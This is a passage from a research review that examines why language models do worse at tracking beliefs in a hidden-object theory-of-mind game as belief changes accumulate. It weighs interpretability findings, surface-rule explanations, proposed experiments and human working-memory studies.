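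The result most relevant to the game is that models averaged 90.0% accuracy when each update simply assigned a new colour, location or status, again with three to seven updates. Llama-3.3-70B got all 90 of these problems right but only 31 of the 60 arithmetic ones. Hou and colleagues caution that the two sets differ in the type of answer as well as the type of update. Still, capable models can evidently find the latest of several overwritten values in a single short answer, and the game's containers work the same way. If belief changes do make the game harder, the difficulty more likely comes from combining those values with who was present, or from comparing belief with fact.

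### Why thinking models still lose accuracy

If a model fails because it has too few sequential steps, writing out its reasoning should help. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer that writes enough intermediate tokens can do computations that it seems unable to do otherwise, including the five-object shell game. Results on arithmetic agree with the theory. When Hou and colleagues asked for written steps and allowed 512 tokens, accuracy on the same 60 problems rose from 31.7% to 88.0%. Twelve of the 18 models made no mistakes, and three of the smallest made 120 of the 130 errors.

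Yet the thinking models Ackerman tested also did worse when beliefs changed more often. This result is the most serious problem for the view that a lack of steps causes the load effect. It is consistent with interference, because a reasoning trace that retells the story adds mentions of outdated beliefs.

One possible reply is that thinking models don't always write down the steps they need. Ackerman quotes a response in which GPT-5-Chat, asked to reason before acting, considers a brick that moves from the box to the basket and back. It writes that the box contains the brick before it lists the moves, so it reached that conclusion without written steps. If thinking models often do this, they would still show some of the drop in performance that load causes in a single pass.

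Another reply is that models may be unable to learn everything that reasoning tokens make possible. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* cites a 2026 theorem by Kraus and colleagues about transformers that must handle longer problems than they saw in training. Under the theorem's assumptions, what these transformers can learn stays within TC⁰ even if they write out their reasoning. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) reaches a more favourable result for some state-tracking tasks, so the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. This reply does not help much with the game, because a fixed number of lookups can solve it.

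Thinking models also perform worse when there are extra events, but this could have a separate cause, such as mistakes in the reasoning itself. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. (The lead author is not the Gong of the n-back studies.) It compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks and found no consistent advantage from reasoning. On HiToM, which includes questions about what one character thinks another thinks, DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.9%, while its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3 scored 69.4%. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score from 58.6% to 68.0%, but OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest.

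These results may exaggerate the harm that long reasoning does. Where they could set a limit, the researchers capped responses at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster around that length, so some of them may be responses that were cut off at the limit, which higher effort would make more likely. Moderate reasoning did help. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step raised its score by about six points, and Qwen3-8B did better when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer than it did with unrestricted reasoning or none.

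A fairer test of the depth explanation would have models write out the steps the task requires. Huang and colleagues devised a suitable prompt, which divides a story into parts and asks the model to describe the situation and everyone's beliefs after each part. GPT-3.5-Turbo did best with three or four parts on benchmarks where the relevant state changed about two to three times, and with one part on benchmarks where it changed about once. In the game, the model would state the contents of each container and each player's beliefs after every event. If a lack of steps causes the load effect, accuracy should hardly depend on the number of transitions. If the effect persists even when the written states are correct, the problem must lie in how the model uses them.

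## The case for surface rules and misunderstood tasks

In the explanations so far, the model does the task it was given, but less well as the load grows. It might instead be following a simpler rule, or doing a different task, that happens to give the right answer on easy items and the wrong one on hard items. Accuracy would then fall with load even though the network had not run out of any resource.

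### The wrong distance

Hu and Lewis made this argument about the n-back task, in response to Gong and colleagues' claim that ChatGPT has a working memory capacity of about three. Hu and Lewis ran the same letter sequences on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind that claim, and on seven open models. The models had to name the letter they were comparing with the current one, as in "f and e are different", so a wrong answer showed how many letters back the model had gone for its comparison.

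All eight models named the right letter every time on the 1-back task, but the four weakest were right only 9% to 15% of the time on the 2-back task. The weakest, Qwen 1.5 14B, named the previous letter at almost every step, which would have been correct in the 1-back task. Even after seeing a fully solved 2-back sequence, it rated 1-back answers as more probable than 2-back answers. In short practice rounds with feedback, it never got two correct answers in a row in ten attempts. We would say that a person who did this had misunderstood the instructions, yet the model's drop in accuracy from 100% at n = 1 to 9% at n = 2 looks like a severe effect of memory load.

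GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 2 27B were in between, at 51% and 57% on the 2-back task. Gemma at first named the letter two back, but it drifted, and from about halfway through the sequence it more often named the previous letter. Hu and Lewis suspected that its early mistakes made later ones more likely, so they replaced its first answers with 1-back answers. The more of these they inserted, the more often Gemma went on to give 1-back answers itself.

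The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, kept to the right task. At n = 10 it named the right letter 57% of the time, and 72% when the prompt also contained solved examples of every easier level. A score that depends this much on examples is a poor measure of fixed capacity. But Llama's accuracy fell as n grew even though it understood the task, so misunderstanding explains only part of the load effect.

Gong later checked for both problems. His prompts kept mistakes from accumulating. The distance that best fitted a model's answers differed from the instructed one in only 14 of 90 combinations of model and n, all in small models at n = 4 or higher. So models using the wrong distance cannot explain why performance got worse between n = 1 and n = 3. However, this check covers only rules with a fixed distance. A model following a looser rule, such as "this letter appeared a few places ago", would accept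 most lures and reject most other non-matches, as Gong's models did.

### A rule that fails when the apple comes back

In the hidden-object game, nonthinking models tend to choose Tell when they should pass, a habit Ackerman describes as reflexive. This habit alone cannot produce a load effect, because a model that always told B would score 50% on True vs False Belief no matter how often B's belief changed. To produce a load effect, a rule must work better on easy stories than on hard ones.

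Psychologists have proposed a rule of this kind for children. *Perceptual access reasoning* discusses the hypothesis that children under about six do not understand belief and instead expect anyone who did not see what happened to get it wrong. Many four- and five-year-olds pass the standard false-belief test but fail a version in which the character's belief is true. Other researchers think these children do understand belief but are confused by such an obvious question.

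A similar rule for the game would be to tell B if the container's contents changed while B was away, and otherwise to pass. To follow this rule, a network only has to detect one change to the container after B leaves. It doesn't have to represent what B believes.

The stories below illustrate how this rule could create a load effect, but they are not part of Ackerman's analysis. In each story, B sees an apple go into the bag and then leaves. Four events follow, after which B has to name what is in the bag.

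| Set | What D does while B is away | Times B's belief becomes false or true again | Correct action | Action under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low load | Puts a brick in the box, then moves it to the basket, the box and the basket again | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| Low load | Puts a brick in the box, moves it to the basket, moves the apple to the box, puts a ball in the bag | 1 | Tell | Tell |
| High load | Moves the apple to the box and back to the bag, puts a brick in the box, moves it to the basket | 2 | Pass | **Tell** |
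| High load | Moves the apple to the box, back to the bag and to the box again, puts a ball in the bag | 3 | Tell | Tell |

If each set contains equal numbers of its two stories, the rule scores 100% at low load and 50% at high load, even though both sets have the same number of events and the rule needs the same amount of memory for each. If the original object returns in a share r of the stories where A should pass, the rule's accuracy is 1 − r/2, so an r of one third would lower accuracy by about 17 points.

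The same rule can also fail on Teammate Knowledge. Suppose D puts a ball in the bag while B is away, and B returns in time to watch D replace it with a brick. B knows what is in the bag, so A should pass, but a model following the rule would tell B because the contents changed while B was away. The same rule could therefore produce a load effect on both tasks where Ackerman found one.

Whether it did depends on how many of Ackerman's scenarios return the original object. In his example of a scenario with several transitions, B's belief becomes false and then true again. He does not report how common such cases are in any of the scenario sets. Ackerman reports that the original, extra-event and low-transition sets all contain the same 26 combinations of epistemic states, but his label for a true belief covers both a container that nobody touched and one whose object came back. Two sets could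 therefore match on every label and still differ in how often the rule fails.

It is also unclear which models might follow this rule. Claude Opus 4.6 apparently does not, since it told B about an orange that nobody had moved. Its scores better fit the simpler rule of telling B whenever B is outside at the end. GPT-5.2 Chat made only one mistake in 60 trials on True vs False Belief. If the object returns in more than one trial of the original scenarios, GPT-5.2 Chat cannot have followed the rule consistently.

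### Words that outweigh the story

Researchers have worried about surface cues since the first reports that language models pass false-belief tests. Ackerman recounts that Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to the stories made models perform much worse. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) argues that researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind partly because they have not settled whether a model should match people's behaviour or the computation behind it. A model with a good surface rule could match the behaviour on one set of stories without matching the computation.

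More recent studies use balanced sets of stories, in which characters are right as often as they are wrong. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 open models on 192 versions of 12 stories about an object that someone moves. Half the versions end with a phrase such as "John thinks the wine is in the", and the other half with one such as "John goes to get the wine from the". The right answer is the same for both endings, but the accuracy of OLMo 2 13B, measured at the end of its initial training, depended heavily on the wording:

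| Story | Ending with "thinks" | Ending with an action |
|---|---|---|
| The character missed the move (false belief) | 93.8% | 54.2% |
| The character saw the move (true belief) | 18.8% | 89.6% |

After "thinks", the model usually answered as if the character were mistaken, even when the character had seen everything. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that people often use "thinks" when a belief differs from the facts, and that models learn this association. To test whether the association affects the answers, they took a smaller OLMo model, computed the difference between its activations for the two endings, and added that difference to its middle layers. In stories without the word "thinks", this raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. Subtracting the difference raised accuracy on true beliefs.

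In Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, the same OLMo model made a stranger mistake about the character who had moved the object and therefore always knew where it was. When a question about this character used "thinks", the model tended to name the old location, and it was more likely to do so when the other character had a false belief. The model was generally good at reporting where the object was and who had moved it. It evidently had the relevant facts, so its mistake doesn't look like a failure of memory.

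These findings raise a doubt about one of Ackerman's control tests. Models were almost perfect at answering "What does B believe the {container} contains?", but he scored this question only on scenarios where B was wrong. If "believe" works like "thinks", it would push models towards the right answer in these cases. Asking the same question when B is right would show how much the wording helped. The wording does not help every model, since GPT-4o Mini usually named the actual contents.

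People are also influenced by individual words, so a model that is influenced by a word does not necessarily ignore beliefs. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 open models with 613 people on the same 192 passages. The word "thinks" pushed people towards the mistaken answer about as much as it pushed the typical model. But whether the character had seen the move affected people much more than it affected any model, and it reliably affected only 14 of the models.

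In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o applies one consistent model of other minds in two situations with the same logical structure. In one, a man chooses between a nearby box and a distant basket, based on which fruit he likes and what he thinks each contains. In the other, a festival visitor chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90.

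In both situations, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a model of human reasoning that combines beliefs, desires and costs. But its predictions in one situation were only moderately correlated with those in the other (r = 0.48). When it inferred someone's beliefs or desires from a choice, it did not reliably predict the same choice from those beliefs or desires. We would expect this if it used different rules in each situation.

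The results provide little evidence about load, since nobody's beliefs change in either situation. The nearby box is also the right prediction in 85% of cases, which leaves little variation for a correlation to detect. GPT-4o was most consistent at inferring beliefs (r = 0.78), the ability that matters most in Ackerman's game.

The game's prompts never use the word "thinks" about B, so that word cannot explain the load effect. But "B leaves the room" could be a similar cue if models have learned from other stories that people who leave usually end up mistaken.

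### What Ackerman's replies exclude

Ackerman accepts that most nonthinking models may rely on "memorized stimulus-response mappings", partly because they often tell B things B does not need to hear. He argues that the more successful ones track epistemic states, and gives several reasons to doubt simpler explanations.

Extra events did not consistently lower accuracy. Across 22 nonthinking models, average accuracy on Teammate Knowledge was 68.1% on the original scenarios and 70.2% on those with more events. This counts against rules that break down when a story is long or crowded. But a model that tells B whenever the contents changed in B's absence would also be unaffected by extra events, as long as they did not involve the container in question. The contrast between events and transitions therefore fits this rule as well as it fits genuine tracking.

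Accuracy recovered when a list of epistemic states replaced the story, which rules out confusion about the scoring. But a model can choose correctly from the list by checking whether the same word names the object in the container and the object B believes is there. Ackerman himself says the list effectively removed the need for anything like theory of mind.

In his third reply, on memorisation, Ackerman reports searching four open collections of training text, about 4.6 trillion tokens, for twelve phrases from the game. Most were rare or absent, and "Inside the room are an empty" never appeared. Models are therefore unlikely to have memorised the game, but they could have learned a rule about absence and change from any story in which someone leaves and something moves. "Leaves the room" appears 192,211 times in the largest collection alone. He acknowledges that the training data of commercial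 models might contain stories with the same structure as his.

The results for thinking models are a more serious problem for the surface-rule explanation. A model that writes down each move should record that the apple is back in the bag, yet thinking models also did worse with more transitions. Reading their reasoning on these stories would show whether it omits the apple's return, or includes it and they tell B anyway.

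### A balanced set of stories

To separate the effect of the number of transitions from that of a surface rule, researchers need stories in which the two vary independently. Departures, and changes that B returns to watch, add transitions without anything happening to the bag while B is away. In the design below, every story starts with B watching an apple go into the bag, and irrelevant moves of a brick give all the stories the same number of events.

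| What happens next | Transitions | Correct action | Action under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| B leaves | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| B leaves, returns, watches D replace the apple with a ball, and leaves | 3 | Pass | Pass |
| B leaves, and D moves the apple to the box and back | 3 | Pass | **Tell** |
| B leaves, then twice returns, watches D replace the object in the bag, and leaves | 5 | Pass | Pass |
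| B leaves, and D twice moves the apple to the box and back | 5 | Pass | **Tell** |
| B leaves, and D replaces the apple with a ball | 2 | Tell | Tell |
| B leaves, and D moves the apple to the box and back, then replaces it with a ball | 4 | Tell | Tell |

A model that follows the rule will fail whenever the apple leaves the bag and comes back, and two returns will be no harder than one. It will do well on all other stories, including those in which B repeatedly comes back to watch. A model that tells B whenever B is outside at the end will fail every story in which A should pass, even the one with a single transition.

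A model that tracks B's belief but loses track as changes accumulate should do worse with five transitions than with three, whether or not B saw the changes. It might fall back on Tell when it loses track, and its mistakes would then still occur only in stories where A should pass. The stories where B watches the replacements are therefore the most informative. The rule gives the right answer in all of them, so it could not cause a drop in accuracy as the number of transitions increases.

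## Whether several agents' beliefs are represented at once

Ackerman suggests that models hold several mental representations at once, but the game never requires a model to represent more than one other player's belief at a time. A model could decide correctly whether to tell B something without representing what C or D believes.

Suppose all the players watch D put an apple in the bag, and then B leaves. D moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag, and C leaves. Finally, D moves the ball to the basket and puts a brick in the bag. B now thinks the bag contains an apple, C thinks it contains a ball, and it really contains a brick. If the question is what B thinks, a network could arrive at "apple" in three ways:

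- **Summary:** The vector at the final position holds B's belief, C's belief and the real contents together, and later layers pick out the one they need.
- **Records:** While processing the story, the network marks beliefs at the positions of the events that produced them. The vector at "apple" might carry a tag for B, and the vector at "ball" a tag for C. The final position fetches whichever belief the question calls for.
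- **Late computation:** The vectors for the story describe events but nobody's beliefs. Once the question names B, the network finds the point where B left and looks up what was in the bag then.

Only the summary closely resembles holding several beliefs in mind. But all three methods give "apple" for B and "ball" for C, so accuracy can't distinguish between them. The load effect can't either, because all three can get worse when beliefs change more often. A summary may become crowded, outdated records may compete with current ones, and a late search has more events and departures to sort through.

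### Putting the question first

Ackerman's prompts don't name the player who must answer until after the story, so a network that works out beliefs during the story has to include players whose beliefs may never be needed. With three other players and three containers, that could mean nine beliefs. Waiting until the story ends avoids this extra work, but the network then has to work out the beliefs it needs in the short stretch of text that follows.

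None of Ackerman's control tests changes where the question appears in the prompt. A useful test would compare two prompts that both end with the usual question. One would also begin with that question, and the other would begin with a sentence of similar length saying only that some player will have to name the contents of some container.

The test should also vary how often C's belief changes. Before B leaves, D could move objects in and out of the basket, with C either watching or outside the room. B would see the same moves in both cases, so only C's beliefs would differ. The three methods predict different results:

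| How the network works | Effect of extra changes to C's belief | Effect of naming B at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Summary with limited room | Accuracy about B falls | Accuracy recovers, because the network can ignore C |
| Records at earlier positions | Little, unless C's records interfere with B's | Little, because the records already exist |
| Late computation | Little | Accuracy rises, because the work can start earlier |

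An improvement would be more informative than no change, since a model might simply fail to make use of the early question.

Ackerman's existing scenarios allow a rougher check. In Teammate Knowledge and True vs False Belief, each of B's possible states appears in three versions, in which the opponent knows the contents, has a true belief about them or has a false belief about them. For a given state of B, the correct action is the same in all three. If models make more mistakes about B when the opponent's belief is false, they may be representing that belief too, but the stories also differ in their events, which could explain the extra mistakes.

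### Two perspectives at the final position

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) provides some evidence for a summary. The researchers gave the open model Mistral-7B short stories, each followed by a statement. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, either in Noor's sight or without her noticing. The statement names either oat milk or almond milk as the pitcher's contents. For each attention head, the researchers trained two probes on the head's output at the last token, one to tell whether the statement was true and the other to tell whether Noor would believe it.

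Linear probes could decode whether the statement was true from many heads. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Noor accepts true statements if she saw the swap and false ones if she didn't. If a head separately encoded only whether she saw the swap and whether the statement is true, a linear probe could get at most three of the four combinations right. Accuracy above 80% is higher than this allows, so these heads seem to carry information that combines the two facts. A single four-way probe could decode both perspectives together from some heads.

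The network seems to compute Noor's view even though the prompt never asks what she thinks. But the only other perspective is that of an all-knowing reader, and no second character holds a different false belief, as C does in the story about the bag. The statement also indicates which contents matter before the researchers read the network's activations, so the network could have computed both perspectives late, after processing the statement.

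Zhu and colleagues then tested whether these representations affect the model's answers. They pushed the heads' outputs in the direction that the four-way probe associated with a false statement that Noor believes. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. The share of stories it got right in both versions rose from 31% to 58%. Pushing the outputs in random directions had almost no effect.

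The results were weaker for a second model, DeepSeek-7B. Its false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly rose only from 37% to 38%. The intervention seems mainly to have made the model more likely to answer that the character was mistaken, without making it better at identifying when this was true.

Later work found similar signals but raised doubts about their robustness. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) decoded a character's beliefs from attention heads in a model that processes video. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that representations of other people's beliefs shift with irrelevant changes in wording, while the all-knowing perspective stays fairly stable. *Mechanist* (2026) describes separate heads for factual judgements and for other people's beliefs. When these heads fail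 to coordinate, another person's belief can distort the model's judgement of the facts, or the facts can override the other person's belief. Errors in both directions suggest that both kinds of information are available at once, though this again contrasts one person's belief with reality.

### Records in the story

Prakash and colleagues provide the best evidence for records. In their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. Llama-3-70B tags each drink with whether its character and object appeared first or second. It does this before the question appears, so the tags are in place for a question about either character. The researchers suggest that models learn this method because they process text before it is clear which information will be needed later.

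The network answers the question by matching the character and object named in it to the right drink. It first retrieves only the drink's place in the order and then uses that to retrieve the word. Prakash and colleagues showed this by copying the vector at the final position from one story into another. Suppose the first story's answer is "tea", which is the first drink it mentions. The second story mentions beer first and coffee second, and its answer is "coffee". Copying the first story's vector into the second after layer 56 makes the model answer "tea", because by then the vector contains the word itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 makes the model answer "beer", the second story's first drink, so at that stage the vector must contain something like "the first drink".

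For most of the computation, the final vector affects the answer by indicating where to look. This is evidence against the idea that the answer comes from a summary of everyone's beliefs. However, the experiment follows only the belief in question, and the vector could also hold the other character's belief without that belief affecting the answer.

The network may also infer some beliefs only when it reaches the question. In some versions, a sentence after the story states whether Bob can observe Carla. The researchers took a version in which he can't and replaced its question and answer vectors with those from a version in which he can. From layer 31 onwards, this changed the model's answer about Bob from "unknown" to the contents of Carla's cup. So the network stores records of who did what, but seems to work out what Bob learned from Carla at the question. The order of the text partly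 forces this delay, because the sentence about what Bob can see comes right before the question. In Ackerman's game, B leaves before the events B misses, so the network could mark those events as unseen straight away.

Sahin and colleagues also found a signal that directs retrieval. When they added the average difference between activations for false and true beliefs at the final position, the heads that retrieve the answer attended more to the object's old location than to its current one. Subtracting it had the opposite effect.

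A signal derived from stories about outdated photographs changed answers about beliefs as strongly as one derived from beliefs. This suggests that the signal means something like "use the old value" and does not contain a particular person's belief. Such a signal would not be enough to tell B's belief from C's in the story about the bag, because both beliefs are outdated but they differ. Sahin and colleagues list keeping two agents' beliefs apart and following repeated updates as questions for future work. They intervened only at the final position, so the network could have computed the signal earlier.

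*Beyond Belief Nesting* provides evidence from longer stories with nested questions, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. For questions the models answered correctly, You et al. prevented the question and answer tokens from accessing the paragraph that settled the answer. The answer's log-probability fell by 16.7 nats in Gemma 4 31B and 12.1 in Qwen3-32B, which divides its probability by about 18 million and 180,000, respectively. Blocking access to a paragraph that settled only an intermediate belief, such as where Amy herself thinks the cake is, lowered the log-probability by just 0.5 and 0.2 nats.

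The question and answer tokens could still attend to all the later paragraphs. If the network had carried a summary of everyone's beliefs forward to the end of the story, hiding one earlier paragraph should have harmed the answers much less. The answers evidently depended on attending to the event that determined them. This fits both the view that the network records beliefs at the event and the view that it computes them late.

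A similar experiment could distinguish between those two possibilities. In the story about the bag, researchers could hide only the sentence "B leaves the room" from the question and answer tokens. If the network has already marked the later events as unseen by B, it should still answer "apple". If it works out B's belief only after the question, it should often answer incorrectly, because the information about when B left is no longer available.

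### Several entities and their attributes

Keeping agents' beliefs apart is a case of binding, or linking each entity to its own attributes. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tests Qwen3-32B on descriptions of eight characters, with four sentences per character. Probes trained on the model's vectors at the full stops could identify the traits of both the current character and the previous one from a single vector, which encoded them in nearly unrelated directions. The traits of earlier characters were harder to identify, except for the first character's.

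A vector can hold information about two people without mixing them up, as a summary would require. But Qwen3-32B used information about the current and previous characters differently. It used the previous character's trait to detect conflicts between neighbouring characters, and information about who came before to answer questions such as who followed Alice. To answer "Is anyone in the story tall?", it used only the information about each character in that character's own tokens, even though the probe could also read the trait from the next character's tokens.

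Bogdan and Lindsey also tested sentences that force two bindings onto the same word: "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." Open models performed near chance when asked what Bob prepares. GPT-4o also struggled, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could handle such sentences. Newer models may have better ways of keeping bindings apart, so results from older open models may not carry over to the models that do best at Ackerman's game.

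The game creates a similar demand, because one event can change the beliefs of everyone in the room. When D puts a ball in the bag, the network could record a separate belief for each player who sees it. More simply, it could record who was present and work out the beliefs later.

Binding also gets worse as the number of pairs grows. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested open models on lists that paired entities with one-word tasks. Each list was followed by filler text and a question about one entity's task. A model's threshold was the number of pairs at which its accuracy fell below the midpoint between chance and its accuracy with one pair. Among 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, the thresholds ranged from 3 to 24, the most the test could measure. The median was 3 for models trained with older methods and 16 for models trained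 with newer methods.

With three containers and three other players, a model must keep at most twelve facts apart: nine beliefs and three actual contents. That is below the median threshold for the newer models, although accuracy may drop well before the threshold. The comparison also favors the models, because the lists state every pair outright and the pairs never change. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) examines how models update bindings when two boxes swap contents, but only for a single swap.

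Each pair has its own position in the text, so a low threshold could reflect difficulty finding the right pair rather than a full final vector. For example, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models confuse neighbouring groups in the middle of a long list.

### Several tasks in one forward pass

A forward pass can do several things in parallel. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* with prompts that mix examples of different tasks. (They are a different team from the Xiong and colleagues who studied interference.) One prompt contained 80 sums, 20 each with answers in digits, English, French and Spanish, followed by "91 + 83 →". Llama-3 70B gave each of the four versions of the right answer a probability between 11% and 52%.

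These four tasks require mostly the same computation, since the network could calculate the sum once and then express it in different ways. Clearer evidence comes from a small model the researchers trained to copy one character from a string of eight. Each training prompt used only one position. When a prompt mixed equal numbers of examples for the second and sixth positions, the model gave each of the two characters a probability of about 50%, so the final vector must have carried information about both.

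The researchers also proved that a transformer with seven layers and K attention heads per layer can carry out K tasks in parallel, given enough dimensions. The architecture therefore allows this, though training may not find such a solution. Larger models in the Qwen family generally handled more tasks at once. However, the mixture of tasks usually disappears once the model produces its first token, because the rest of the answer follows whichever task that token belongs to.

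It would be a mistake to treat every mixed output as evidence of several mental models. Xiong and Cai's team describe the mixture roughly as

P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) · P(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over the possible tasks. The second factor expresses uncertainty about which task the prompt calls for. Suppose a model that has to say what B thinks is in the bag gives "apple" 60% and "ball" 40%. It might be representing B's and C's beliefs and partly confusing them. But it might also represent only B's belief and be unsure whether B saw the ball, or it might favour "ball" because the word appeared more recently.

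When a prompt contains examples of two tasks, a model can reasonably divide the probability between their answers, but when a prompt asks what B believes, any probability given to C's belief is an error. A network that represented both beliefs well would therefore give nearly all the probability to the correct answer, "apple", and its output would show no sign of C's belief.

### Showing that two beliefs are present and used

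Probes can detect beliefs that never appear in the output, though the network may not use them. A probe may also rely on a cue that usually accompanies an agent's belief, such as agent B's absence. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on stories in which B leaves but B's belief is still true. If they read B's belief from one token position and agent C's from another, both could be present without any single vector encoding both.

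To show that a network uses both beliefs in one pass, the question must depend on both. For the story about the bag, it could be "Do B and C think the same thing is in the bag?", with a one-word answer. Researchers would then change the network's representation of one belief at a time:

| Change to the network | B's belief | C's belief | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | apple | ball | No |
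| Change B's belief to "ball" | ball | ball | Yes |
| Change C's belief to "apple" | apple | apple | Yes |
| Make both changes | ball | apple | No |

The last row, where both changes are made, matters most. If each change merely pushed the model towards "yes", the two together should push it further that way. If the answer instead switched back to "no", that would mean the network compares the two beliefs.

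*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a way to make such changes. Its prompts list two entities with their attributes and then ask about one of them. At the question, the researchers subtract the average vector for the first entity's place in the list and add the average vector for the second's. If the model uses these vectors to track position, it should name the other entity's attribute. The researchers compute the averages from half the entities and test them on the rest, so the vectors can't simply encode particular names.

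For beliefs, the averages would come from matched stories that differ only in whether B saw the ball go into the bag. The change should not affect the model's answers about C's belief or about what is really in the bag. If it does, it may have altered the network's record of the event itself. Changes of the same size in random directions should have no effect.

Where the changes work would help identify the network's method. If they work in the final vector before the network has compared the beliefs, that vector holds a summary of both. If they work at the story's positions, the network has stored records there. If they work only at or after the words that name B and C in the question, the network probably computes the beliefs late.

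## How far the comparison with human working memory holds

People also find it harder to consider what others think when their minds are busy. In *Reflexively mindblind*, Lin, Keysar and Epley (2010) studied how well people consider a speaker's intention when following instructions. People with less working memory capacity were worse at this, and a second task that demanded attention also impaired performance. Lin, Keysar and Epley concluded that people start from their own knowledge and consider someone else's only if they have mental resources to spare.

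Ackerman's load result looks similar to the human results, but many systems get worse as a task gets harder. The comparison therefore depends on what the human experiments loaded and on whether models also show the more specific signs of human working memory.

### What load does to human mentalising

Schneider, Lam and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive Load Disrupts Implicit Theory-of-Mind Processing*, tested whether load disrupts belief tracking even when people haven't been asked to track beliefs. Adults watched films in which a puppet moved a ball between two boxes while an actor was in the room or away. When the actor returned, the film froze and an eye tracker recorded where the viewers looked. Viewers who track her belief should look longer at the empty box when she wrongly thinks the ball is in it than when she is right about where the ball is. In the films where she was right, the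 puppet had moved the ball to the other box and back while she was away, just as D moves the apple out of the bag and back in the hidden-object game.

Schneider and colleagues compared three groups of 18 people. The first group only watched the films, the second also heard letters they could ignore, and the third counted how often a letter matched the one two places earlier while watching. Counting was hard. The third group got 45% of the totals right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Only the first group looked longer at the empty box when the actor was mistaken. The second group looked longer at the box with the ball, so they seem to have tracked the ball but not the actor's belief about it. The third group showed no preference for either box.

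This evidence is fairly weak. The groups were small, the difference between them was only modestly significant (p = 0.034), and other researchers have had trouble reproducing related results. *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated* largely failed to reproduce an earlier finding that people look in advance at where a mistaken character will search. Kulke and Hinrichs (2021), in *Implicit Theory of Mind under realistic social circumstances measured with mobile eye-tracking*, acted out the events live and also found no clear evidence of belief tracking. Neither study repeated Schneider and colleagues' task.

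Cognitive load could disrupt either working out what another person sees or choosing between that person's view and one's own. A picture task helps to separate the two. A figure faces one wall of a room with red dots on its walls, and participants confirm how many dots they or the figure can see. People make more errors when the two views differ, even if the question is only about their own view, so they seem to register the figure's view without being asked. Qureshi, Apperly and Samson (2010), in *Executive function is necessary for perspective selection, not Level-1 visual perspective calculation*, gave 32 adults a second task and found that it affected choosing between the views but not working out what the figure saw.

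Qureshi and Monk (2018), in *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation*, repeated the test with a memory load. Fifty-four students held a string of letters in mind during each picture, one letter fewer than the most they could manage. Errors rose in every condition. To separate the two processes, Qureshi and Monk estimated C, the probability that a person deliberately answers from their own view, and A, the probability that the figure's view drives the answer when this control fails:

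P(correct when the views agree) = C + A(1 − C)

P(wrong when the views differ) = A(1 − C)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C. Under load, C fell from 0.55 to 0.28 and A from 0.64 to 0.54, so the letters seem to have impaired both processes, and control more than automatic registration. Judging the figure's view also impaired memory for the letters. People recalled 71% of the letter strings when asked about the figure's view, compared with 77% when asked about their own. Interference in both directions suggests a shared limited resource, although seeing what someone else sees is much simpler than tracking a false belief.

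All these experiments add a second task, whereas Ackerman adds belief changes within the same task. An unrelated second task can show that mentalising shares a resource with something else. Extra belief changes make the mentalising itself harder, so they can lower accuracy even if mentalising shares no resource with anything else.

*Theory of minds* (Meyer and Collier, 2020) comes closer to Ackerman's design. Thirty-seven people watched clips from a television series that showed which characters were friends, lovers, rivals or enemies. They then saw how one or three characters felt and had to work out how another would feel. For example, Piper should be unhappy if her fiancé is unhappy, but a little happier if her enemy is unhappy. In a control task, people alphabetized the characters' names. Accuracy across the two tasks was 82% with two characters and 55% with four, and the drop was about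 the same in each task.

But brain activity differed between the two kinds of load. A network associated with thinking about other people became relatively more active as the number of mental states rose, and relatively less active as the number of names rose. Meyer and Lieberman (2012) had earlier argued in *Social Working Memory* that demanding social thought relies on this network as well as the usual working memory network. So even within one person, equal drops in accuracy can come from partly different systems.

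Meyer and Collier told participants to consider the characters one at a time, from left to right, and to adjust their estimate at each step. A trial with four characters therefore requires more successive updates as well as more memory, the same ambiguity as in Ackerman's experiment. Memory for relationships alone seems to suffer less from load. In *Social working memory in adolescence*, participants remembered on average 16.15 of 18 connections under low load and 14.91 under high load. *A human working memory advantage for social network information* used a similar test with 241 adults, in which low load meant three people or cities and high load meant four. Adding one person to a network is a smaller change than going from two characters to four, so the drops in performance aren't directly comparable.

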